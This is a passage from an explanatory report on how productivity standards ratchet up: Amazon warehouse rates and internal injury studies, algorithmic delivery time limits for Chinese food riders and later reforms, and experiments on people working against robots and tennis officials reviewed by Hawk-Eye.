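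Since extra speed earns no bonus, a worker who cares only about pay and effort would aim to stay just above the bottom group. She could hold back a lot of output without losing pay, which a picker with a bonus can't do. But the safe speed depends on how fast her colleagues work that week, so she needs a margin, and if everyone adds a margin, the safe speed rises.

Some sites have offered small prizes, holding "power hours" or giving vending-machine coins to fast workers, although company policy forbids gifts that encourage people to work faster. Many workstations also offer games in which a player advances by working faster. According to an internal auditing tool, the games raised players' productivity by 20 percent over time, compared with workers who didn't play. The games may not have caused the whole increase, because people who choose to race their colleagues may differ from those who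 don't. Amazon says the games are voluntary and are meant to make the work more engaging.

### Did the rates go up?

The available figures don't show whether Amazon's rates for pickers have risen. An internal study from August 2020 gave the current rate at robotic sites as 282 an hour. Another found that pickers at such sites averaged about 266 an hour in 2021. Between August and December 2023, four pickers told the committee that Amazon expected 350 or more. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2021 figure is actual output, the 2023 figures are targets reported by four people, and the 2020 figure could be either. Sites also differ in their equipment and in the goods they handle.

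Workers described pressure that grew with their success. One said that managers pushed anyone who met the rate "to beat your best number". This is a ratchet in the ordinary sense, but supervisors applied it in conversation, and the worker's account doesn't show that the official rate changed.

Amazon has loosened at least one rule. It used to count any unplanned gap of five minutes or more between scans as time off task, and now it starts counting only once the gaps add up to a longer total. Amazon also argues that it delivers faster because it stores goods closer to customers, which doesn't require anyone to work harder. So there is good evidence that Amazon uses a rule that could ratchet expected rates upward, but little evidence of how much they have risen as a result.

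### Project Soteria

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring rates, paused discipline for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. Total injury rates fell 40 percent below their 2019 level. An internal team investigated why in a study called Project Soteria. The team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 workers and tested 42 possible influences on injuries, from staffing levels to the weight people lifted.

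The team found that injuries rose with the number of items a worker handled per hour. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slow work, which the team thought might result from "stress and fear of being terminated". The team also estimated that each extra 15 hours of flexible time off made a reported injury 15 percent less likely.

This evidence doesn't prove that speed or discipline caused the injuries. Many things changed at once in March 2020. A worker with a sore shoulder may slow down, get a write-up and only then report the injury, in which case the injury led to the write-up. Someone who can rest at home for a few days may recover without reporting anything.

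The Soteria team nevertheless recommended that Amazon keep its pause on disciplining workers for low speed while the team investigated further, and that it test more generous time off. Senior leaders refused. According to the team's August 2020 paper, the leaders wanted more detailed proposals that would lower injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or making deliveries late. The team then looked for the highest rates Amazon could demand without increasing injuries. For pickers at robotic sites, it settled on 341 an hour, but only if Amazon also made seven other changes, including full staffing and at least a sixfold increase in unpaid time off.

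When Amazon resumed disciplining workers for being too slow in October 2020, it followed one of the team's proposals and applied the rule to the slowest three percent, before returning to five percent. This fits poorly with its later statement that it never used Soteria.

In 2021 the team moved pickers at a warehouse in Washington State to another job for at least a quarter of each shift. Injuries to muscles, joints and tendons fell by half. The pickers' average rate dropped from 300 to 260 an hour at first, but by the end of the pilot it had risen above its starting level. The pilot covered only one site and lasted about three months. Amazon has since said it uses job rotation at some facilities, though some workers told the committee that managers applied it inconsistently.

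The Soteria team's last known proposal, in 2022, was to space robot arrivals at each station 10 to 15 seconds apart. Amazon asked Core AI, a separate group of its economists and engineers, to check the team's analysis. Core AI concluded that Soteria's methods were flawed and that faster workers had lower injury rates. People who averaged 250 units an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The group suggested that slow workers might have more "frailty", meaning they were inherently more likely to be injured.

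Core AI compared fast workers with slow ones, but an employer setting a rate needs to know whether a given worker would be safer if she slowed down. Fast workers may well get hurt less often than slow ones, because strong and healthy people find it easier to work fast. Core AI acknowledged in its report that it had no data on the rates people were aiming for and couldn't follow anyone over time, so it couldn't rule out that some people were slow because they were already hurt.

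A pilot with longer gaps between robots could have helped answer the question, but Amazon didn't run one after Core AI advised against it. Amazon instead tested more frequent safety meetings for new hires and concluded that these reduced strain injuries.

Amazon now says it rejected Soteria because of flaws in the method, and notes that a Washington State judge heard testimony about them before ruling that the state hadn't shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The objection may be sound, but Core AI examined only the proposal about robots, two years after Amazon's leaders had turned down the first recommendations to protect productivity and delivery times.

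### Project Elderwand

Around 2021, a second team, working on Project Elderwand, studied how many times a picker at a robotic site could repeat the same movement before the strain on her lower back became excessive. The team put the upper limit at 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers were averaging 2,398 a shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

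The team estimated that keeping to the limit would cut the risk of strain injuries by 19.1 percent. This figure looks too high. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a cut of 19.1 percent, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. But it also estimated that each extra 100 items per shift raises the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. At that rate, keeping to the limit would cut the risk by only 3 or 4 percent. The two estimates can't both be right unless they refer to different kinds of injury.

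To enforce the limit, the team proposed changing a program that already suggested a 30-second stretch or breathing exercise every hour. The new version would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast until they had taken a break. The team proposed first running a small test to measure disruption to the business, and warned that the test would be too small to show any effect on injuries.

Amazon says the pilot showed that the intervention was ineffective. An Amazon witness in the Washington State case said more narrowly that the software couldn't enforce the limit for technical reasons. That is a reason to reject the software, but Amazon could still have told pickers to aim for 216 an hour. The pickers who spoke to the committee were expected to work at least 62 percent faster than that.

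### Injury rates and who to compare them with

American employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid. The figures below, which the Senate HELP Committee compiled from government data, are recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers.

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
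| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers this comparison because its warehouses in this category average 1,400 employees. The committee objected that only 40 percent of them have 1,000 or more, and that Amazon employs nearly 80 percent of everyone who works in an American warehouse of that size, so the company is largely comparing itself with its own warehouses. The average for warehouses of all sizes in 2023 was 4.8, and Amazon's rate was nearly double that of all other companies' warehouses combined. A comparison with non-Amazon warehouses of similar size would be fairer than either side's choice, but few such warehouses exist.

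The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. Amazon emphasizes the fall since 2019, which was an unusually bad year, but its 2023 rate was only about 10 percent below its 2017 rate.

Amazon and its critics also define a serious injury differently. Amazon counts injuries that keep someone off work, and reported that these fell by 75 percent between 2019 and 2023. Its critics also count injuries that put someone on lighter duties. An employer can reduce Amazon's measure by giving injured people easier tasks instead of time off, which may be good for them or may bring them back too soon. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, calculated that Amazon had 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 workers, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry (The Nation, 2024). Amazon replied that the categories are subjective and that competitors report under different industry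 codes.

*Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, put Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of other warehouses. It also found that 38 percent of Amazon's workers were at sites where the recordable injury rate had risen. Amazon reported that the recordable rate in its American warehouses fell by 16 percent in 2025, to 39 percent below 2019, which would put it at about 5.5. The rate of injuries causing time off work didn't change over the year. Some of the improvement may reflect a wider trend. According to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026), American private employers reported fewer injuries and illnesses in 2025 than in any year for more than two decades.

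All these rates depend on what employers record. Workers told the committee that Amazon's on-site first-aid staff delayed sending them to doctors, which would keep some injuries out of the count. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its records found only small clerical errors.

Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers across the United States for *Pain Points* (2023). About 41 percent said they had been injured while working there, and 52 percent felt burned out. In the previous month, 69 percent had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion. The injury figure can't be compared with the yearly rates because it covers a worker's whole time at Amazon and relies on workers' own judgment of what counts as an injury. People in pain may also have been more likely to respond. Even so, the survey reached far more people than the Senate staff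 did, and it measured exhaustion, which injury logs don't record.

An overall injury rate can also hide opposite trends in severe and less severe injuries. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, compared Amazon's robotic and conventional sites and found that severe injuries were roughly 40 percent lower at the robotic sites, while less severe ones were roughly 77 percent higher. Robots spare workers miles of walking and some heavy loads, but they bring the next shelf as soon as the last one leaves, so workers repeat the same reach and twist all day. Consistent with this, Amazon's own analysts found in 2022 that injuries and productivity were strongly correlated at robotic sites, but weakly or not at all at several other kinds of site. They hadn't allowed for other differences between sites, such as how long people had worked there.

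The Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* found that injuries also rose by as much as 59 percent when orders surged during peak periods in 2023, such as the Prime Day sale. Longer hours and extra staff would raise the number of injuries even if the work were no more dangerous, and a speed-up that follows customers' orders is not a ratchet.

### How workers cope

Many of the workers who spoke to the Senate HELP Committee skipped safe technique to save time. Amazon tells workers to use a step stool for high shelves and to find a partner for anything over 50 pounds. But fetching a stool takes time, and a colleague who stops to help falls behind on her own quota. One woman asked for help with a 90-pound item caught in a conveyor belt and was told to hurry because she was behind on her quota. She lifted it alone and ended up with three bulging discs and four dislocated ribs.

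These shortcuts raise the measured rate, and Amazon sets expectations from what the team achieves. If most stowers at a site reach 300 an hour by stretching instead of fetching the stool, 300 becomes the rate that the vast majority have shown they can reach. A stower who follows her safety training may then be unable to reach it. The count is accurate, but it no longer measures how fast people can work safely.

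Workers respond to idle-time records mainly by trying to protect themselves. One worker timed every interruption on a watch and another carried a notebook, because a manager might question a gap days or weeks later. Several said they were afraid to use the toilet. Managers adapted too, writing up more people for behaviour, attendance and safety when Amazon paused discipline for slow work in 2020.

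Counting units also gives a stower a reason to choose small, light items when she can and leave the awkward ones for others. That would raise her rank without getting more stock put away.

Amazon's rule would make it hard for workers to sustain a collective slowdown like the one in Roy's machine shop. If all 100 workers in the earlier example dropped by 30 units an hour, the work would be easier and the expected rate might fall, but the same five people would still be at the bottom. Each of them could escape by speeding up a little, which would push someone else into the bottom five, so any agreement would break down first among the people with the most to fear. Open protest doesn't have this weakness, and The Nation reported that some workers have organized petitions against the productivity goals.

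Sanders's letter cites turnover of about 150 percent a year, or 150 departures for every 100 jobs. Seasonal hiring and ordinary job changes account for some of that. But if slow or injured workers are more likely to leave, those who remain will be faster on average, and the standard can rise without any of them speeding up. New hires counteract this effect because they are usually slower. Once they pass 160 hours, they enter the weekly ranking and take places at the bottom that longer-serving workers would otherwise fill.

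## Food delivery in China: time limits that fell as riders sped up

China has more than 10 million delivery riders, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Most who deliver meals ride electric scooters, and an app sets a time limit for each order. For years, Meituan and Ele.me ran nearly the whole market, and their time limits kept getting shorter.

In September 2020 the state-owned magazine Renwu published an investigation suggesting that time limits had fallen partly because riders sped up. Its reporters had spent six months talking to about 30 riders, as well as station managers and sociologists. Chuang (2020), a collective that writes about China, translated the article into English. In it, former Meituan station manager Jin Zhuangzhuang remembers receiving three "speed up" notices from the company between 2016 and 2019. The maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre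 delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018.

### How fast riding could shorten the limit

In the suspected loop, software uses records of earlier trips to predict how long a delivery will take. The app turns this prediction into a time limit, and a rider who misses it loses money. To avoid that, riders speed, run red lights and ride against traffic. Their faster trips enter the records, so the software predicts shorter times for later deliveries.

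A Shanghai rider told Renwu that riding against traffic saved him about five minutes per delivery. Suppose a delivery takes 40 minutes for a rider who obeys every traffic rule, and the limit is also 40 minutes. If every rider saves five minutes by riding against traffic, the average recorded time falls to 35 minutes, and software that sets the limit at the predicted average will lower it to 35. A rider who obeys the rules will then be five minutes late, even though he is no slower than before. Amazon's stowers create the same problem when they skip the step stool.

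How far the limit falls depends on how much time managers add to the average delivery time that the software predicts. Meituan's stations expected riders to be late on no more than about 3 percent of orders. Because delivery times vary, a rider who meets that target must usually arrive well before the limit. If times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five minutes, a rider with a 40-minute limit has to average about 31 minutes. If the company sets the next limit by adding five minutes to that average, the limit falls to 36 minutes. If it adds nine, the limit stays at 40.

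### What is documented and what reporters inferred

*STTM* (2024), a paper on forecasting delays in food delivery, describes how Ele.me used a neural network to predict the time from a customer's order to its delivery. *MRGRP* (2025), a paper on predicting couriers' routes, includes a model that learns by comparing its predicted arrival times with the actual ones. A model trained this way on recent trips will tend to predict shorter times once riders get faster.

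The link between those predictions and shorter limits is an inference. Renwu wrote that riders' own data helped push them to go faster. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) described a "vicious cycle" in which riders met their time goals "only to see them reduced the next time around". But the companies refused to discuss their algorithms with Renwu, and a Meituan engineer called the details a trade secret.

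The cuts Jin remembers came with notices from Meituan, which suggests that managers decided on them. His figures don't show whether managers did so because records showed riders arriving early, which would make this a ratchet, or because they were trying to beat Ele.me, which would make it an ordinary speed-up. The figures are also one man's recollection, although other evidence is consistent with them. An Ele.me rider in Beijing saw his shortest limit for two kilometres drop from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019, and Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports that the industry's average delivery time fell by 10 minutes in three years.

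Deliveries could also have become faster without anyone riding faster. In the newspaper column *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈*, Hong Kong accounting professor 黃 (2020) attributes the shorter limits partly to the growing number of riders and even more to machine learning that removed slack from deliveries. With more riders, one is more likely to be near the restaurant, and better software can give a rider several orders along the same route.

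At 25 kilometres an hour, the legal maximum for electric scooters since 2019, a rider covers three kilometres in about seven minutes, a small part of the 38-minute limit. Riders spend most of the remaining time waiting for kitchens, lifts and red lights, and handling other customers' orders. They can do little about a slow kitchen, so they try to make up the time on the road.

Some limits may have been too short from the start. The video blogger Caodao, who worked for Meituan for less than a week, found that its app gave her walking routes, which ignore the direction of traffic. The app also based its time estimate on the shortest route, even when most of it ran against traffic. Routing errors like these can produce an impossible limit even if riders' speeds are never used to set it.

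### The accident figures

Reporters have documented many cases of dangerous riding. 文 (2022), a reporter for Legal Daily, described a Beijing rider who had 50 minutes to collect and deliver four orders. The rider ran two red lights, rode against traffic three times and repeatedly exceeded 50 kilometres an hour. He said the penalty for a late order could be more than he would have earned from it.

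It's harder to tell whether shorter limits caused more accidents. Sina Online reports 117 accidents involving food and parcel couriers in Shanghai in 2017, with nine deaths and 134 injuries. Caixin reports 325 in the first half of 2019, with five deaths and 324 injuries, and says that Meituan and Ele.me riders each accounted for about a third. At that pace, injuries would have risen almost fivefold in two years while deaths hardly changed, possibly because police had begun recording more minor accidents. The number of riders and orders was also growing, and neither source gives accidents per order or per kilometre.

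Renwu relied on similar counts, including 196 accidents and 155 casualties among delivery riders in Chengdu in 2018. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had been in contact with nearly a hundred riders, told the magazine that shrinking limits must be the main cause of the rise in accidents. Riders' accounts strongly support a link between deadlines and dangerous riding, but accident totals can't show how many crashes would still have happened with longer limits.

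### Why riders didn't slow down together

If fast trips were shortening the limits, a general slowdown should have lengthened them. Roy's workmates managed something like this in their machine shop, but there were far more delivery riders. Meituan and Ele.me each reported about three million by 2020. The first rider to slow down would hardly change a prediction based on so many people's trips, but he would lose money immediately if he delivered late. Meituan's gig riders, who chose their orders through the app and had no fixed shifts, lost half their fee for being even a minute late.

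Full-time riders worked in smaller groups. Jin said that a station had at most 30 riders, which might have been few enough to agree on a slower pace. But late orders lowered the whole station's rating and income, so a slow rider threatened everyone's pay, whereas in Roy's shop a fast worker did. The lowest-ranked 10 percent of stations in each region also risked elimination every year, and supervisors at several levels contacted riders who were often late.

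Turnover among food delivery riders was also high, according to *平台经济的劳动权益保障挑战与对策建议* (陈, 2020), a study of their labour conditions. Caixin reports that the industry gained 1.39 million riders in 2020 as the pandemic put people out of work. Someone who started that year had never had an hour to ride three kilometres and might not have known that the limit used to be longer. Riders who refused an order knew that somebody else would take it.

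Police detained riders who tried to organize strikes independently, according to *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022). Riders still went on strike, and the labour group China Labor Bulletin, cited by Chuang, counted ten reported strikes by food delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019.

### What they did instead

Most riders tried to deliver within the time limit. None of those who spoke to Renwu had a scooter that met the new national standard, and theirs could typically do about 40 kilometres an hour. They shared cigarettes with cooks to get their orders moved up the queue. One kept a bottle of Coca-Cola in his delivery box to refill any customer's cup that spilled on the way. Another, when delivering to the fourteenth floor, would climb to the seventh and ask the customer to come down and meet him.

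Some riders gamed the measure by marking an order as delivered while they were still waiting for the lift. They could be fined 500 yuan if the customer complained. If the company used these false times in its predictions, it would have underestimated how long it took to reach the building and given the next rider even less time for the lift. Restricting output does not make the standard harder for other workers in this way.

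The pressure also affected how riders saw themselves. When he started, Zhu Dahe, the Ele.me rider in Beijing, obeyed every traffic rule, lost pay every day for lateness and decided he must be incompetent. The feeling faded as he learned the roads and got used to riding against traffic. He told Renwu he still struggled with depression.

### The longest of four estimates

Meituan responded to the article the next day by promising riders eight minutes of flexible time. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which critics saw as an attempt to shift responsibility onto customers.

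In July 2021 seven government agencies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" when assigning and assessing deliveries. They called for a "moderate algorithm" with looser time limits. A wider regulation on recommendation algorithms later required both companies to file descriptions of their systems with a government registry. Sheehan and Du trace these rules to the Renwu article, though they add that it appeared just as the government was turning against large technology companies. An employee at one platform confirmed that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

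That September, Meituan explained how it sets delivery times. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), the company calculates four delivery times for each order and uses the longest. A machine-learning model produces one from the details of the order and local supply and demand. Meituan calls the other three "protection times". One reflects local conditions such as traffic, another adds up how long each step of a delivery typically takes, and the last depends mainly on distance.

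Suppose the model predicts 31 minutes and the protection times are 34, 36 and 38. The rider gets 38 minutes, the longest of the four. If riders speed up and the prediction falls to 28, the rider still gets 38. This breaks the loop as long as at least one protection time doesn't fall. But the typical time for each step presumably also comes from past trips, and managers can change the time allowed for a given distance. In the disclosure, Meituan explains how it chooses among the four numbers but doesn't commit to keeping any of them from falling.

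The Beijing rider who ran two red lights did so in November 2022, more than a year after these changes.

### Stopping the clock at red lights

Meituan's predictions already allowed for the average wait at traffic lights. A rider who ran a light could use that time elsewhere, while one who met several long red lights fell behind. On July 31, 2026, the company began adding the actual wait at 1,100 junctions in Suzhou back to riders' time limits. The traffic police share the state of each signal, and Meituan combines it with the rider's location. One rider gained 2 minutes and 9 seconds on a single order. The system also added this time to the other orders she was carrying, and her next delivery got four extra minutes in total.

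央视新闻's *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, gives police figures for Suzhou. The city's 65,000 to 70,000 riders were involved in more than 6,800 accidents in the first half of the year, roughly one for every ten riders. In the first month or so of the scheme, riders' red-light violations fell 27.5 percent and accidents involving riders fell 12.4 percent, compared with an equal period beforehand.

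These results are encouraging but weak evidence. There was no comparison city without the scheme, and a month is a short time, during which weather, policing or the number of orders could have changed. The scheme protects riders from being late, but they are paid per delivery, so they still have a reason to run red lights, which lets them fit more orders into an hour. The clock also keeps running when a kitchen is slow or a gate is locked.

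Competition between platforms can also shorten time limits, even if the software never learns from fast riders. In June 2026, Meituan, JD and Ele.me's successor Taobao Flash Sale agreed in Beijing to set reasonable delivery times and not to compete over minutes. *美团、淘宝闪购、京东外卖就不开展“分钟级竞速”、合理促销达成共识* (杨, 2026) reports that the city's market regulator organized the talks. The three companies later promised to try the red-light scheme in parts of Beijing.

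### From fines to points

Meituan began replacing fines for full-time riders in 2022 and for gig riders in December 2024, when it started a trial in Quanzhou. Gig riders now have a card that works like the points system on a Chinese driving licence. They lose points for late orders and gain them for punctual ones. Riders whose score falls too low must take training or stop accepting orders for a time. Taobao Flash Sale gives its gig riders a service score that starts at 70. A late order lowers the score by at most two points, and riders above 75 get an extra reward.

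On November 26, 2026, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the country's official union body, announced that 18 platforms had signed agreements on their work rules and algorithms. The agreements cover more than 25 million workers in food delivery, ride-hailing, road freight and parcel delivery. Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale have ended fines for lateness everywhere under these agreements. 赵 (2026) reports in a business newspaper article, *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, that the federation held 68 consultation meetings beforehand and plans further talks in individual cities. Earlier reforms had mostly been voluntary trials, and companies that changed first feared losing out to those that didn't.

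The law scholar Yan Tian told 陆 and 陈 (2026), in *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了*, that platform workers are too numerous, varied and mobile to organize easily within one company. Industry-wide unions negotiated for them instead. This partly solves the problem that kept riders from slowing down together, because a union can ask for more time without any rider having to deliver late first.

The available trial figures suggest that customers lost little. 甬派's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), a news summary from Ningbo, reports that in some trial cities the share of late orders rose by about 0.8 percent while the complaint rate fell by 12 percent. It doesn't name the cities or the original source, or make clear whether 0.8 means percent or percentage points. If 3 percent of orders had been late before, the rate would now be 3.02 percent on the first reading and 3.8 percent on the second, an increase of over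 a quarter. The article attributes the fall in complaints to calmer riders, but platforms have also begun showing a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute, which may have made customers more patient.

### Can points create the same pressure?

When Renwu investigated Meituan, the company already had a points system alongside its fines. In one city, a gig rider who completed 200 orders in a week with 97 percent on time reached Gold rank and earned a bonus of 220 yuan. He could be late six times and keep the bonus, but a seventh would cost him all of it. By comparison, losing half of a 6.5-yuan delivery fee would have cost him about 3 yuan. The points reset to zero every week, so he had to earn his rank again.

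The newer scores have a similar weakness near their thresholds. A Taobao Flash Sale rider on 80 points can be late twice without losing the extra reward, while one on 76 can lose it with a single late order. A rider suspended from Meituan loses all the income he would have earned during the suspension. Still, a rider with a good score can now wait at a red light and deliver a meal late without losing any money that day, whereas under the old system he would have been fined.

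How much riders benefit from the end of fines for late deliveries depends largely on details they may not be able to see. 秦 (2026) welcomes the change in the editorial *为平台取消超时罚款叫好*, but notes that punctuality still affects who gets orders first and how large the rewards are, and warns that local stations could bring back fines under another name. 许 (2026) argues in the commentary *取消超时扣款折射治理温度* that riders will remain under pressure unless companies publish how scores affect access to orders.

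If ending the fines leads riders to slow down, their slower trips could produce longer predicted delivery times, reversing the loop. But nothing in the terms that 赵 lists would stop a company from shortening its limits again if riders sped up. One rider, Huang Lixiang, told reporters that he felt calmer without the fines, although he was usually on time and they had rarely affected him. He would still like another five or ten minutes for each delivery.

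## People measured against a machine: a robot rival, tennis umpires and radiologists

Chinese delivery riders' time limits were based at least partly on other riders' trips. In some jobs, the standard is set by a machine that does the task itself, so workers can't lower it by slowing down. The evidence on how people respond comes from a laboratory robot, ball-tracking cameras in tennis and baseball, and mock jurors who judged radiologists for missing what an AI system had found.

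### Counting letters against a robot arm

For the 2019 paper *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues paid 60 people to compete with a robot arm. The person and the robot each counted the letter G in strings of 20 characters and put a block in the bin marked with the answer. Each correct answer earned a point, and a wrong one prevented further answers for ten seconds. People played ten two-minute rounds and could stop early in any of them.

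A lottery decided whether the person won each round's prize, which was between 10 cents and $3.80. A tie with the robot gave the person a 50 percent chance of winning, and each point ahead or behind raised or lowered that chance by one percentage point. The experimenters randomly varied the robot's speed between rounds, so it finished with 5 to 45 points, and a screen showed its projected score. People scored about 20 on average, which gave them a 65 percent chance of winning against the slowest robot and a 25 percent chance against the fastest.

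One more correct answer was therefore always worth one percentage point, so people had a financial reason to try even against a fast robot, which they would not have had with an unreachable target. Still, when the robot's score rose from 5 to 45, the human score fell by 1.72 points, or 8.4 percent.

One participant reported working less hard against a fast robot because they mistakenly thought that, under the rules, the effort would gain them less. Another skipped rounds in which the prize was too low or the robot too good. A minority worked harder against better robots, including someone who tried hardest when the chance of winning was lowest.

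The robot had a larger effect on how people felt. Over the same range of speeds, they liked the robot less as it got faster, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, although they rated it as more competent. Their confidence in their ability to do the task fell by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. The task was the same in every round, and their slightly lower scores explained almost none of the drop.

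Kshirsagar and colleagues had expected some discouragement because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Someone who expects to win would be more disappointed by losing, and so has more reason to avoid it. Suppose the prize is $2 and one more point adds 2 cents to a person's expected winnings. In the paper's model, if losses count twice as much as gains, that point feels worth 2.6 cents to someone with a 65 percent chance of winning and 1 cent to someone with a 25 percent chance.

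The model also implies that people will work harder for larger prizes and that a fast robot will discourage them more when the prize is large. The experiment showed no clear sign of either effect. Every five seconds, a robotic voice read out each person's chance of winning, which may have distracted them from the money.

A follow-up experiment makes loss aversion a more plausible explanation. In *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023) ran the game with 60 more people and changed the rule so that the robot's points raised the person's chance of winning. High robot scores no longer discouraged people. Human scores rose slightly with the robot's score, though by too little to rule out chance, and the difference between the two experiments was clear. If people had given up because they saw a high "score to beat", the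 same high number should have discouraged them under both rules.

People also liked the fast robot better when it helped them. They still felt somewhat less able beside it, but the effect was less than a third as large.

Dreyfuss and colleagues give the example of a car factory in which a worker assembles body parts and a robot welds them. If the year-end bonus depends on the factory's total output, a faster robot makes the bonus more likely. If managers judge each person separately, a faster robot can make the worker look like the one slowing down the line. The employer can therefore choose whether a faster robot threatens the worker's pay.

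These effects on effort were small, and so was the effect of the prize money, which suggests that most people worked at close to their usual pace whatever was at stake. Participants had no job at risk and spent at most 20 minutes in paid competition, so the experiments provide little evidence about how years of losing to a machine would affect someone's effort or confidence.

### Working beside a robot that is no faster

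People may also work less hard beside a machine that sets no standard. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019), in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, tested 192 people on a computerised assembly line. Three workers took 12-second turns copying coloured patterns onto a grid, earning one cent for each correct cell and losing one for each mistake. In half of the conditions, a computer program replaced one of the three. The researchers set its accuracy to match the average human's.

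People who worked with the program produced about 8 cents less per five-minute period than those in all-human groups. That is a little over 2 percent of the roughly $3.68 a perfect worker would have produced. The loss seemed slightly larger when the group shared its earnings equally than when each person earned a piece rate, but neither result was conclusive on its own.

Corgnet and colleagues attribute the loss to missing social pressure. Under shared pay, people in the second position produced about 35 cents more when a person came after them than when the program did. However, anyone with a person after them also had the program before them, which may explain part of the difference. Under piece rates, the people who slowed down beside the program were mainly those who had shown in a separate test that they disliked earning less than others. They seem to have competed against people but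 not against software. Participants in groups with a program reported no more stress or displeasure than those in groups without one, which counts against the idea that they resented it.

*Peer effects in an automated world* (2023), the published version, advises firms to allow for this weaker social pressure when they automate. The same reasoning applies to output restriction, which at Hawthorne depended on wiremen who cared how fast their workmates worked and would punish a rate-buster. Replacing some of the crew with robots would probably make it harder to enforce both hard work and an agreed ceiling on output, though this experiment tested only the effect on hard work.

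### Two kinds of mistake on a tennis court

In March 2006 the men's professional tennis tour began letting players challenge line calls. The Hawk-Eye system uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct where a ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. A large screen shows the result to the stadium. A player gets two or three challenges per set and loses one only if the official was right. Officials still make the first call, without seeing what the cameras recorded.

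In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024, revised November 2026), Almog, Gauriot and colleagues examined how this changed the officials' first calls. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could check calls from both periods against the same cameras. They compared 109 men's singles matches without challenges with 589 that had them.

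Once players could challenge calls, officials called more out balls in. Before that, they had wrongly called "in" about a quarter of the balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, which is less than a third of a ball's width. With challenges, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. For balls landing up to 20 millimetres inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 percentage points lower.

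The second figure could be due to chance, but a larger fall in wrong "out" calls on balls that landed slightly further inside the line is harder to dismiss. When the comparison covers only tournaments that appear in both periods, the shift is about 30 percent smaller, and with so few tournaments, chance could explain it.

The table covers all balls within 100 millimetres of the line, without adjusting for differences between matches.

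| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls |
|---|---|---|
| First calls, before challenges | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| First calls, with challenges | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Left after players' challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 |

### Why officials might prefer one mistake

Almog and colleagues trace the shift to what happens after camera review overturns a call. If the official called an out ball in, the players kept playing, and the reversal normally just gives the point to the challenger. If the official called a good ball out, the rally stopped, so the chair umpire must judge whether the challenger's opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. That decision can start another argument in front of the crowd. An unsure official can reduce that risk by calling the ball in.

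Officials moved toward wrong "in" calls, even though these mistakes were more likely to be exposed. Players' challenges corrected 34 percent of wrong "in" calls and only 22 percent of wrong "out" calls. Suppose an official thinks a ball is equally likely to be in or out. If he cared only about public reversals, he would prefer to call it in only if a reversed "out" call felt at least 1.6 times as bad as a reversed "in" call. The extra ruling and the interrupted rally could plausibly make it feel that bad, but nobody measured how officials felt.

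Officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. They became more likely to call later close balls in after the cameras reversed an "out" call, and less likely after the cameras reversed an "in" call. The response to a reversed "out" call was stronger than the response to a reversed "in" call. It was also stronger than the response to a challenge that the official won, so being overruled seems to have mattered more than the attention a challenge draws.

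Officials may also have learned from the replays that they were calling too many balls out. Before challenges were introduced, they called in only about 43 percent of balls within 20 millimetres of the line, which fits research showing that people misjudge where fast-moving objects land. With challenges, the figure was 49 percent. Learning alone should have made the closest calls more accurate, yet the error rate for serves within 20 millimetres of the line rose by about 7 percentage points.

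According to a leading official of the time, nobody told the officials to call more balls in, and for the first couple of years their formal grades took no account of Hawk-Eye. The prospect of a public correction seems to have been enough to change their calls.

Officials also showed no sign of concentrating less because the cameras could catch their mistakes. Among balls between 20 and 100 millimetres from the line, mistakes fell by about 2 percentage points, from 8 or 9 percent. Officials may have been trying harder where care could help, while choosing the safer mistake when the ball was too close to the line to judge by eye.

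Fewer mistakes overall don't guarantee a better result. The researchers calculate that officials' changed behaviour makes the cameras more valuable if both kinds of mistake do equal harm, but less valuable than their accuracy alone would suggest if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call. The two kinds of mistake are probably about equally harmful in tennis, but often aren't in medicine.

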